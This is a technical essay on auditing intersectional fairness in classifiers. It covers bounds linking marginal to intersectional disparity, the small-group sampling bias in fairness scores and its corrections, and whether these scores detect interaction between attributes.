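Small disparities between marginal groups do not, in general, guarantee small disparities between cells, but additional information about the population can make a guarantee possible. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau studied what information is enough. They focused on audits of perhaps 10 to 20 attributes, where some cells have no data.

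Their measure is the same quantity as differential fairness. They compute it once for the cells and once for each attribute. Two conditions make the marginal values sufficient:

- The attributes are independent in the whole population. Knowing someone's gender and age, for example, says nothing about their race.
- The attributes are also independent among people who receive the same prediction.

The result follows from Bayes' rule. A cell's selection rate equals the overall rate multiplied by the cell's share of the people selected and divided by its share of all applicants. Under independence, each of those shares is a product of marginal shares. The cell's rate is therefore:

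cell rate = overall rate × (rate for women / overall rate) × (rate for Black people / overall rate) × …

with one factor for each attribute. The highest rate belongs to the cell that combines the best-treated value of every attribute, and the lowest to the cell that combines the worst-treated values. The ratio between these cells is the product of the marginal ratios. Equivalently, their log ratio is the sum of the marginal log ratios. If the measure covers several outcomes, the auditor adds up the log ratios for each outcome and keeps the largest sum.

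For a single outcome such as selection, the second condition only has to hold among the people selected. Suppose four independent binary attributes each have a selection ratio of 0.8, and the employer selects half of the people with no disadvantages. Each disadvantage then multiplies the selection rate by 0.8, so people with all four are selected at 0.8⁴ = 0.41 times the rate of people with none, or 20.5% compared with 50%. Yet each attribute on its own would just meet the four-fifths mark in the federal guidelines on employee selection.

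The mean absolute difference barely reflects this. If each attribute divides the applicants in half, the marginal rates are 36.5% and 29.2%, a gap of 0.073. The maximum gap between the 16 cells is 0.295, but their mean absolute difference is 0.085. Only one of the 120 pairs of cells shows the full accumulation. In 55 pairs, each cell has an advantage that the other lacks, so the effects at least partly offset each other.

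### How realistic the conditions are

Independence of the attributes in the whole population is not enough. Molina and Loiseau give an example with four equal cells, two with a selection rate of 0.25 and two with 0.75, arranged so that every marginal rate is 0.5. The marginal log ratios are all 0, but the intersectional one is ln 3, or about 1.10. The example is a milder version of the loan classifier, with attributes that are independent among applicants but correlated among the people selected.

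Correlation between attributes can produce the opposite error. For the employer that ignores race but selects 80% of men and 20% of women, the marginal ratios are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for gender and 0.74/0.26 = 2.85 for race. Their product is 11.4, but the largest ratio between cells is only 4. The race gap results from the gender disparity, so the product counts that disparity twice. Without the independence conditions, the combined marginal ratios can be too low or too high.

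Molina and Loiseau say the conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied". For a yes-or-no classifier, the full version of the conditions is even more restrictive than this suggests. Becker, Geiger and Meek (2013) state a property called weak transitivity in *Perfect Tree-like Markovian Distributions*: if two attributes are independent in the whole population and also within each of the two outcomes, then at least one of them is independent of the outcome and so has no marginal gap.

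To see why, suppose being a man and being white both raise the chance of selection. Men then make up a larger share of the people selected than of the people rejected, and so do white people. If gender and race were independent within each of these two groups, gender and race would be correlated among all applicants.

At most one attribute can therefore have a gap when all the conditions hold for a binary classifier, and the intersectional score equals that attribute's score. The example with four ratios of 0.8 avoids this restriction because it requires the attributes to be independent only among the people selected. They are slightly correlated among the people rejected.

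With more than two outcomes, there can also be gaps on several attributes. *Dependence and Relevance* (Geiger and Heckerman, 1993) describes a variable whose four values record the results of two fair coin tosses. The variable depends on both tosses, yet the tosses are independent whether or not its value is known. Similarly, an AI system might make two separate decisions about each person, one influenced only by gender and the other only by race.

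### Bounds when the conditions fail

For the general case, Molina and Loiseau limit the disparity between most pairs of cells instead of the worst pair. They pick a prediction at random, in proportion to how often the classifier makes it, then draw two people independently from those who received it and compare the rates of their cells. A classifier is "(ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair" if the absolute log ratio of these rates exceeds ε with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the absolute log ratio is at most ε in at least 90% of such comparisons.

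They argue that a company may not need to guarantee fairness for groups it almost never encounters. This permits severe treatment of a very small minority, an objection they also raise against size-weighted subgroup unfairness. They reply that δ makes explicit how much of the population the guarantee may leave out.

They compare the two approaches on a population with one group that makes up 1% and 990 groups of 0.1% each. The classifier first selects everyone in the largest group and half of each small group. It then selects everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495, while still selecting everyone in the largest group. For 99% of people, their group's distance from the overall rate rises from 0.005 to about 0.5. The size-weighted score stays at 0.00495 because the largest group determines it both times. The probabilistic measure does change.

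The main theorem gives a value of ε that is always large enough:

ε = u + 2√2 × s/√δ

The first term, u, is the sum of marginal log ratios from the independent case. The second is a penalty for departing from independence. To find s, the auditor compares the actual share of each person's cell with the share that independence would predict, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The standard deviation of these logarithms across the population is σ₁. Repeating the calculation among people with the same prediction gives σ₂. Then:

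s = (σ₁^(2/3) + σ₂^(2/3))^(3/2)

If both independence conditions hold, s is 0 and only the sum of marginal log ratios remains. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a quantity's standard deviation to limit how often it can be far from its average. One practical advantage is that the error in estimating s depends on the size of the whole sample, not on the number of people in each cell.

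With δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 8.9 times s, so s = 0.08 is enough to double the ratio that the bound allows. In the example where men make up 90% of one race and 10% of the other, s is about 1.8 and ε is about 18.7. The bound therefore guarantees only that 90% of comparisons have a ratio below roughly 140 million, even though no ratio between cells exceeds 4. Molina and Loiseau also derive a bound from Chernoff's inequality, which is usually tighter but harder to compute. They acknowledge that their bounds are "not very effective" and value them mainly for showing how independence connects intersectional and single-attribute measures.

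### Grouping attributes and the census experiment

The sum of marginal log ratios can still serve as an estimate, and grouping correlated attributes can improve it. An auditor might have too little data to examine every combination of four attributes but enough to combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Each pair then acts as a single attribute with more values, and only the pairs have to be independent of each other.

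Molina and Loiseau build the groups of attributes step by step, starting with each attribute in its own group. At each step, they consider only mergers of two groups for which the data include every combination of values with every prediction, and they make the one that gives the lowest s. They stop when no such merger is possible. With enough data, all the attributes end up in one group and the estimate converges to the true intersectional score.

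They tested the method on a sample of 2,458,285 people from the 1990 US census, using a classifier that predicted poverty. To know the true score, they needed sets of attributes for which every combination appeared with both predictions. They found about 100 such sets of eight attributes and used 12. The attributes included sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. They then drew samples of 100 to 2,000 people and estimated each score as if only the sample were available. Eight attributes define at least 256 cells, so even the largest samples had fewer than eight people per cell on average.

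The comparison method was Bayesian and added a fixed number of imaginary people to each cell to avoid zeros. With 2,000 people, its estimates hardly changed when the true score changed, because the imaginary people largely determined the result. The sum of marginal log ratios was reasonably close to the true score on average, and grouping improved the estimates. The theoretical bounds were far above the true values.

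The sum performs well only on some data. The researchers also generated 12 artificial populations with ten attributes and random differences between cells. Each marginal rate was an average over 512 random cells and therefore close to one half, so the sum was close to 0 whatever the true score. They call this one of the worst cases for their approximation. The contrast suggests that disparities in the census data mostly accumulated across attributes, while those in the artificial data cancelled out in the marginal rates. An auditor with only marginal results cannot tell which of these has happened.

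Molina and Loiseau advise against the approximation when there are enough data to estimate the cells directly. Much later work has tried to make direct estimation possible with less data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) credits their analysis with showing when marginal guarantees suffice, but combines Bayesian models with concentration inequalities to put limits on the uncertainty of estimates for small groups. Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use regression to estimate performance in each cell and report considerably more accurate results than calculating each cell separately, especially for small cells. Their method also tests which attributes and combinations are needed to explain the differences, so it can check whether marginal effects are enough without assuming independence.

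## How small groups distort the comparison

The formulas and guarantees so far treat each group's rate as known, but auditors usually estimate it from a sample. Suppose a system accepts half the members of each of two groups in the long run, and an auditor observes 100 people from each. The two observed rates will match exactly only about 6% of the time. Because a disparity measure takes the absolute value of the gap between them, gaps in opposite directions never cancel out, and chance can only raise the score of a perfectly equal system.

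### Gaps between groups that a system treats alike

If two groups of n people have the same true rate p, the expected gap between their observed rates is approximately:

√(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The first factor, about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute value for a bell-shaped distribution. The second is the standard deviation of the difference between the two observed rates. With p = 0.5, the expected gap is about 0.06 for groups of 100 and 0.11 for groups of 25. Here n counts only the people used to calculate the base metric. If a cell has 100 applicants but only 10 are qualified, its true positive rate is as noisy as any rate based on 10 people.

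Splitting the same people into more groups raises the score even when the system is fair. The table shows the expected scores for 1,600 people whom a system accepts at random with probability 0.5.

| Groups | People per group | Mean absolute difference | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
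| 64 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The mean absolute difference grows only because the groups shrink. The maximum gap grows faster because it also compares the groups with the highest and lowest estimates, and chance is likely to push these further apart when there are more groups. An auditor who found a gender gap of 0.02 and a maximum gap of 0.18 across 16 cells could easily conclude that single-attribute results had hidden a serious disparity, when there was none.

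The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With 100 people per group and rates near one half, a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.07 on average, but a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.20. Noise therefore inflates the measured gap much more for fair systems than for very unfair ones.

### Correcting the score

Lum and colleagues proved that several summary rules are biased upwards and tested six of them in a simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six rules overestimated the true disparity, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model with equal true disparities by age and by language would therefore look worse on whichever attribute had more categories.

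For one rule, the variance of the group rates, the bias has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group rates

The sampling variance of a group's rate is p(1 − p)/n, which the auditor can estimate from the data and subtract. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

In the simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and 80% accuracy in every group, the true variance between groups is 0, but sampling adds 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. That is a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points between groups with the same true accuracy. When the groups' true accuracy ranges from 10% to 90%, the true variance is 0.055 and sampling adds about 0.004, so the correction is only about 7% of the true variance.

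Measuring the score's uncertainty is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and recomputes the score each time. The observed data already contain sampling noise, and each new draw adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice the usual sampling variance from each bootstrap score. The table shows how often 95% intervals actually contained the true variance.

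| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also tested an income classifier on American census data, using eight age groups, five racial groups and their 40 combinations. For the true positive rate, the uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity, but the twice-corrected intervals included zero. The data were therefore consistent with equal treatment but did not show it.

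Many of the race-by-age cells in these data contain only one person, so their observed rates must be 0 or 1. The correction then estimates the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, as 0 and subtracts nothing for these cells, even though their rates are the noisiest.

Doubling the corrected variance gives a corrected average of the squared gaps between pairs of groups. The mean absolute difference can't be corrected by simple subtraction, because its bias depends on the true gaps, which the auditor doesn't know. An auditor can instead shuffle the group labels to see how large a score chance alone produces, as in the study of the COVID-19 risk model.

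### Borrowing strength from other cells

Another approach is to improve the estimates for individual cells before summarising them. Herlihy, Truong, Chouldechova and Dudík worked with a sample of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The sample had 2,689 female patients, of whom 620 were over 80, but only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 cells defined by gender, age and race, 8 had fewer than 10 patients.

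Their method, called structured regression, predicts each cell's rate from three kinds of information:

- Each attribute value has an effect that applies to every cell with that value. The effect of being Hispanic, for example, draws on data from all eight Hispanic cells.
- Each cell also has an effect of its own, which can represent any interaction between the attributes.
- Other characteristics, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays, can explain part of the differences.

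The method penalises large effects, and the researchers choose the penalty's strength by checking predictions on held-out data. The estimates equal the raw rates when there is no penalty, and a very strong penalty gives every cell the same rate.

The method therefore allows for interactions but includes them only when the data support them. One shared effect can explain a pattern across eight cells more simply than eight separate effects. A small cell with an unusual rate usually has too little data to support a separate effect, so its estimate stays close to what the single attributes predict. This is a problem for a study of whether marginal and intersectional scores agree, because the method can create some of the agreement the study is meant to measure.

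Across 20 samples and six base metrics, the improvement over the raw rates was largest in cells of 25 patients or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older and simpler methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, improved the estimates about as much.

Empirical Bayes shows the mechanism in one line. It moves each cell's rate towards the overall average and keeps only this share of the distance:

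share kept = true variance between cells / (true variance between cells + sampling variance of the cell)

Suppose the average selection rate is 0.20 and the cells' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a cell has 6 people and an observed rate of 0.50, its estimate keeps about 9% of the observed rate's distance from the average, which gives 0.23. If the cell has 600 people and the same observed rate, its estimate keeps about 90% of that distance, which gives 0.47.

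Better estimates for individual cells do not necessarily give a better disparity score. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.050 and the sampling variance equals their variance, the raw rates have a standard deviation of 0.071 and the adjusted rates 0.035. A mean absolute difference calculated from the raw rates would be about 41% too high, and one from the adjusted rates about 29% too low.

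Several papers from 2026 use related methods. *MESD* includes empirical Bayes adjustment in an intersectional measure of how stable a model's explanations are. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* uses the same adjustment in a secondary analysis of small patient groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* takes its approach from small area estimation, which survey statisticians developed for large samples with few observations in each area.

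All these methods require the number of independent observations. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed speech recognition errors in 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. They found a clear interaction between race and gender when they treated every recording as independent, but no evidence of one when they averaged the errors for each speaker.

### Counting only statistically certain gaps

An auditor can leave the rates unadjusted and test whether each gap is larger than chance would explain. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares each group with everyone else and flags a gap only if its 95% interval excludes zero. For one small group in models trained and tested on 20 random divisions of the COMPAS data, a fixed threshold of 0.1 indicated unfairness in roughly half the divisions, while the interval test gave the same answer every time. In census data, the test also detected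 a gap below 0.1 in a large group, which the fixed threshold missed.

Some groups are too small for the test to flag. If a system rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can show that the system disadvantages it.

A yes-or-no test does not measure how large a disparity is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same intervals into a score called the significant excess. A group's score is zero if its interval contains zero, and otherwise it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The overall score is the average across groups.

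The table applies this to the employer with 1,000 applicants. The second column gives each cell's gap with all other applicants. The other columns give the significant excess for the original data and for a sample a quarter of the size with identical rates. For simplicity, the calculation uses ordinary large-sample intervals.

| Cell | Gap with everyone else | Excess, 1,000 applicants | Excess, 250 applicants |
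|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Black men | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average size | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The employer treats people the same way in both samples, but the smaller sample almost halves the score. Raw gaps make small cells look more unequal than large marginal groups, while the significant excess makes them look less unequal, so neither measure gives a like-for-like comparison between marginal and intersectional disparity.

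The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises gaps for which there is enough evidence. The researchers compared it with six other fairness methods on five data sets, looking for models that at least halved the significant excess in true positive rates. SAFER had the lowest prediction error (log loss) on all five. On the census data, its error was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for the next best method. On the German credit data, the errors were 0.535 and 0.536, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because its training objective approximates the measure the researchers used to judge the results.

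In the German credit data, an ordinary model averaged 0.3 statistically certain violations among about 31 groups, so there was almost nothing to correct. Removing SAFER's evidence threshold and increasing the fairness penalty raised the error from 0.53 to 0.69, about the error of a model that gives everyone a probability of one half. With the threshold, the error stayed at about 0.53 under the same penalty.

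In artificial data with known disparities, an ordinary penalty without the threshold reduced the gaps in very small groups by 0.090 on the training data but by only 0.037 on new data, because much of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise. SAFER reduced the same gaps by 0.098 on the training data and 0.071 on new data.

In the artificial data, the significance test also often missed real gaps in small groups. Every disadvantaged group had a true positive rate 0.15 below the reference group's, and the test detected this gap in about 9% of groups with 5 positive cases, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. The researchers therefore advise auditors to publish raw gaps, intervals and group sizes alongside the score, and to treat an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved. Auditors who suspect harm can also examine how the system makes decisions and which information it uses.

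### The dilemma of small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. Ignoring noise leads auditors to report unfairness that isn't there, while requiring statistical significance can lead them to overlook real unfairness to groups with little data. Those groups often include the people fairness audits are meant to protect.

They illustrate the choice with two tests of whether a model is accurate enough for every group. The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that every group reaches the required accuracy. Both use the same interval around a group's observed accuracy m:

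m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The optimist looks at the upper end and the pessimist at the lower end. Suppose the required accuracy is 70%.

| Observed accuracy | People in group | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 44% to 76% | Fair | Unfair |
| 60% | 1,000 | 57% to 63% | Unfair | Unfair |
| 80% | 25 | 67% to 93% | Fair | Unfair |
| 80% | 1,000 | 78% to 82% | Fair | Fair |

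With 25 people, neither test can distinguish a group for which the model works badly from one for which it works well, so the choice of test determines who is disadvantaged by the missing data.

Himmelreich and colleagues judge fairness measures partly by two requirements. "Minimal justice" means the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. "Incentive compatibility" means, among other things, that a measure must not reward people for avoiding data collection.

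Size-weighted subgroup unfairness multiplies a group's gap by its share of the data, so the score depends on the group's size as well as on how the model treats it. If the permitted score is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, because even a gap of 1 would pass. If a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.14, although the model has not changed.

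The researchers say both of their tests satisfy minimal justice because the required accuracy is the same for everyone. This is true of the stated standard but less convincing in practice. The optimist's test counts a group of 25 as unfairly treated only if its observed accuracy is below about 54%, but a group of 1,000 if its observed accuracy is below about 68%.

They acknowledge that the optimist's test can also reward having less data, since more data may reveal a problem. In their experiments, the optimist's score generally rose as they added data, but they also retrained the models on the larger samples, which tends to improve accuracy. An audit of a finished model involves no retraining, so extra data would usually lower the optimist's score by narrowing the interval.

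The number of tests makes the dilemma worse. With the 2,592 cells in the European example, testing each cell at the 5% level would flag about 130 by chance even if the system treated everyone alike. A stricter level would prevent most of these false alarms but make real disparities in small cells harder to detect.

### What noise does to rankings

Suppose one system has no gap between two groups and another has a true gap of 0.05, with rates near one half. If an auditor tests each system on a separate sample with 100 people per group, the fairer system shows the smaller measured gap only about 57% of the time. With 800 people per group, this rises to about 86%. A single-attribute score can therefore rank systems more reliably than an intersectional score from the same data, because its groups are larger.

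Noise also weakens the observed correlation between two measures. If their errors are independent:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between systems that reflects real differences. If reliability is 0.9 for the single-attribute measure and 0.5 for the intersectional one, the observed correlation will be about 0.67 even if the true correlation is 1. This calculation is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation. A correlation of 0.67 in a study of rankings may therefore reflect real disagreement, noise or both.

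Sampling errors in single-attribute and intersectional scores are often not independent. When an auditor calculates both from the same people, a rate for Black women that is low by chance can raise the gender gap, the race gap and the intersectional score together. This can make the measures appear to agree more than they do. Even among systems with no real disparities, the scores would tend to rise and fall together.

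Splitting the data in half separates these effects:

1. Divide the people in each cell at random into two halves, using the same division for every system.
2. Calculate both scores for every system in each half.
3. Correlate each measure's scores in one half with its scores in the other. This estimates its reliability.
4. Correlate the marginal scores from one half with the intersectional scores from the other, do the same with the halves swapped, and average the two results.
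5. Divide that average by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation between the measures is 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√0.4 = 0.95. Without noise, the two measures would rank the systems almost identically. Repeating the procedure with many random splits makes the result depend less on any one of them. With only a few systems, the corrected value is still unstable and can exceed 1.

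An auditor can use the bootstrap for the more practical task of checking whether the data support a particular ordering. The auditor resamples people within each cell, uses the same resample for every system, and counts how often one system scores lower than another. If the order reverses in 30% of the resamples, it is safer to treat the two systems as tied. Bootstrap intervals for the rank correlation itself need more caution, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy and tends to lower the correlation.

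The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty in very small cells. If a system makes no errors on the six people in a cell, every resample will have an error rate of zero. The Bayesian method in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* avoids this by drawing error rates from a distribution that allows for nonzero rates even when the sample contains no errors.

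## Whether intersectional scores detect interaction between attributes

Even a precisely measured intersectional score leaves open what kind of disparity produced it. Critics of these scores argue as follows:

1. Intersectional discrimination is more than the sum of discrimination by race and discrimination by gender.
2. Common intersectional scores respond to any difference between cells, including a difference that is just such a sum.
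3. A high score therefore does not show that a system discriminates intersectionally.

The second premise follows from the definitions of the scores. If the employer selects 30% of Black women, 40% of Black men, 50% of white women and 60% of white men, the interaction contrast is zero, but the mean absolute difference between pairs of groups is 0.167.

The first premise is only one reading of the theory. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes an additive model, in which disadvantages accumulate, from an interactive one, in which attributes have joint effects beyond accumulation. It places most AI research closer to the additive model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes to Crenshaw the idea of discrimination that "cannot be reduced to any single dimension". This claim is weaker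 than the first premise, because the sum of two penalties also cannot be reduced to a single dimension.

Crenshaw's 1989 article describes Black women as often suffering the combined effects of separate race and sex discrimination, and sometimes suffering discrimination specific to Black women that is not the sum of the two. An intersectional score that responds to both kinds of discrimination covers something Crenshaw was concerned about, but it does not distinguish between them.

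### Five simulated loan data sets

In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) define four types of discrimination by whether the two marginal gaps and the interaction contrast are zero, and test how the scores respond to each type. The examples in the last column are the lenders and employers from earlier sections.

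| Type | Marginal gaps | Interaction contrast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One | Zero | Lender that accepts all men and no women |
| Multiple | Both | Zero | Employer that selects 30% of Black women |
| Intersectional | Neither | Not zero | Lender that accepts only Black men and white women |
| Compounded | Both | Not zero | Employer that selects 20% of Black women |

The researchers then simulated five sets of 10,000 loan applications, assigning each applicant's gender and race by separate fair coin tosses. Education, income, savings and the details of the loan also affect the decision. The table gives the strength of the bias they added to the approval rule, and its last column sums the effects that apply to Black women.

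| Data set | Gender | Race | Gender × race | Total for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

They calculated four measures from the simulated decisions:

- Demographic disparity is one minus the ratio of the lowest cell rate to the highest.
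- "Slift" is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two cells' approval rates.
- "Elift" is the largest logarithm, ignoring its sign, of the ratio between a cell's rate and the overall rate.
- Subgroup unfairness is the size-weighted measure that Kearns and colleagues introduced.

Scores were lowest in the data without bias, higher in the single-axis data, and higher still in the intersectional, multiple and compounded data. In further simulations, all four measures rose steadily whether the researchers strengthened two separate effects or only the interaction. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures are more sensitive to additive discrimination than to interaction and conflate the two.

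They also trained a logistic regression on each data set and applied eight measures to its predictions. Scores were again higher when the data contained additive bias. This is weaker evidence about the measures, because an ordinary logistic regression gives gender and race separate effects unless its inputs include their product. The model could therefore lose part of the interaction before the measures are applied.

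The near-zero scores on the unbiased data are also less informative than they look, because the researchers rescaled each measure's five results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The lowest result would become 0 even if its original value had indicated a large disparity.

### The interaction-only data also contain marginal gaps

The intersectional data set does not fit the researchers' own definition. This follows from the paper's equations but is not stated in the paper.

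The simulation codes women and Black people as 1, and men and white people as 0. The product of gender and race is therefore 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else, so the interaction term changes only Black women's approval rate. When the approval rate in one of four equal-sized cells differs from the others by r, both marginal gaps are r/2, although the definition requires them to be zero. By the paper's definitions, this data set is compounded.

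The researchers could have removed the marginal gaps by coding the two values of each attribute as −1 and 1. The product of the two codes would then be 1 for Black women and white men and −1 for Black men and white women, as in the loan classifier. A system biased in this way would treat white men as badly as Black women, which is not the situation intersectionality theory describes.

The paper's definition is a larger problem than its data. An employer that refuses only Black women and treats everyone else alike creates two marginal gaps, one by race and one by gender, so the definition does not count this as intersectional discrimination. The simulated data may be closer than the definition to what the theory means by the term.

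The data sets also differ in the strength of the bias. The listed coefficients total 2.00 for the intersectional data and 1.75 for the multiple data. If they acted only through the approval rule, demographic disparity and slift would be higher for the intersectional data, apart from sampling noise, but the reported values are higher for the multiple data. Some of the difference may come from the effects of gender and race on education, income and the other financial variables, which the equations also allow. The paper's tables don't list the strengths of those effects.

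A fairer comparison would give every pattern the same largest gap. The invented rates below do so for four cells of equal size, listed in the order Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

| Pattern | Rates | Marginal gaps (gender, race) | Size of contrast | Demographic disparity | Elift | Subgroup unfairness | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.050 | 0.27 |
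| Two separate penalties | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| Only Black women penalised | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Opposite gaps | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.050 | 0.27 |

On every measure, two separate penalties score no higher than either pattern with interaction. Elift and subgroup unfairness are highest when only Black women are penalised, because their rate is then furthest from the overall rate. The claim that these measures respond more strongly to additive bias therefore depends on the effect strengths the researchers chose, and their experiment does not establish it.

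The claim that the scores mix single-attribute disparity with interaction still holds, and it can be shown without an experiment. Separate penalties for being Black and for being a woman can produce the same marginal gaps, demographic disparity and mean absolute difference as a penalty on Black women alone. The mean absolute difference can match because the smallest of its three components doesn't affect it.

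Comparing the largest gap with the sum of the marginal gaps does not distinguish the two patterns either. In a finding that Němeček and colleagues describe as seminal, the disparity between subgroups exceeded the sum of their marginal disparities. Such an excess is evidence of interaction when the cells are equal in size, but the lack of an excess is not evidence against interaction. When only Black women are penalised, the largest gap is 0.4 and the marginal gaps also add up to 0.4, because the penalty widens both of them. The whole gap of 0.4 still comes from interaction, since the race gap among men and the gender gap among white people are both zero.

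### The same rates with and without interaction

An auditor who uses the interaction contrast still has to choose whether to measure it in ratios or differences. Suppose a company selects 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. Within each race, women are selected at half the rate of men, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. On the difference scale, the gender gap is 20 percentage points among white applicants and 10 among Black applicants, so the interaction is 10 points.

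This conflict is unavoidable when both attributes matter. Let p be the rate for white men, and suppose being a woman multiplies the rate by a and being Black multiplies it by b. The four rates are p, pa, pb and pab, and the contrast in differences is:

p − pa − pb + pab = p(1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose one attribute multiplies the selection rate by a, another multiplies it by b, and having both multiplies it by ab, so there is no interaction in ratios. If the baseline rate p is above zero, the interaction in differences is p(a − 1)(b − 1), which is zero only if a or b equals 1, meaning that one of the attributes has no effect. Two attributes that both affect selection can therefore be free of interaction in ratios or in differences, but not in both.

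On the difference scale, the combined disadvantage in the example is smaller than the sum of the two gaps. Subtracting both gaps from the white men's rate predicts that the company would select no Black women (0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0), but it selects 10%. The selection ratios show no interaction, but the rejection ratios do. The rejection rates are 60% for white men, 80% for white women and Black men, and 90% for Black women, so women's rejection rate is a third higher than men's among white applicants and an eighth higher among Black applicants.

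The definitions in Kanubala and Valera's paper use differences in probability, while their general model adds the effects first and then converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the curve is the usual logistic one, white men have a 50% chance of approval, and the penalties are 0.85 for being a woman and 0.90 for being Black. The approval rates are then about 30% for white women, 29% for Black men and 15% for Black women. Subtracting both gaps from 50% would give about 9% for Black women, so the contrast is 0.06 and the "multiple" pattern becomes compounded even though the model has no interaction term. The simulation replaces the curve with a cut-off, which can distort additive effects in a similar way.

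Some interactions do not depend on the scale. If the race gap favours white people among women and Black people among men, no increasing transformation of the rates can make the two gaps equal. The same holds if the gap is nonzero among women and exactly zero among men. In an audit, a gap that is reversed or absent in one group is therefore stronger evidence of interaction than two gaps of different sizes in the same direction.

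### Measuring a disparity without identifying its cause

One reply to the critics is that a disparity measure describes outcomes and need not identify their causes. An auditor who looked only for interaction would report nothing about the employer that selects 30% of Black women and 60% of white men. American adverse-impact analysis also begins with the outcome. As *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* explains, a ratio below four-fifths counts as initial evidence, and the employer must then defend the selection method as job-related.

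Philosophers disagree about what more intersectionality theory requires. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) argue in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* that some of the theory's characteristic claims are causal, and that researchers can state and test them with causal graphs. On this view, neither the interaction contrast nor the mean absolute difference settles whether such a claim is true, because both only describe rates. For example, the contrast could be nonzero because the Black women who applied had less experience than the other applicants, not because the employer reacted to the combination of race and gender.

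In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) objects to defining intersectional fairness as equality between subgroups. Kong argues that this approach focuses on combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, and neglects the systems of oppression behind them, such as racism and sexism. Kong also argues that it leaves auditors either to keep dividing people into smaller groups or to choose protected groups arbitrarily. A better statistic for interaction would still only compare subgroups, so it would not answer the objection about neglecting oppression.

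The reply therefore justifies using the scores to measure disparity, but not describing every high score as intersectional discrimination or every low score as intersectional fairness. The distinction also matters in practice because, as Kanubala and Valera point out, the source of a disparity affects the remedy. Suppose the employer raises selection by 10 percentage points for all women and by 20 points for all Black applicants. If it previously selected 30% of Black women, all four cells reach 60%. If it selected only 20%, Black women reach 50% and remain 10 points behind everyone else. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal inference methods that separate the direct, indirect and interaction effects of each attribute.

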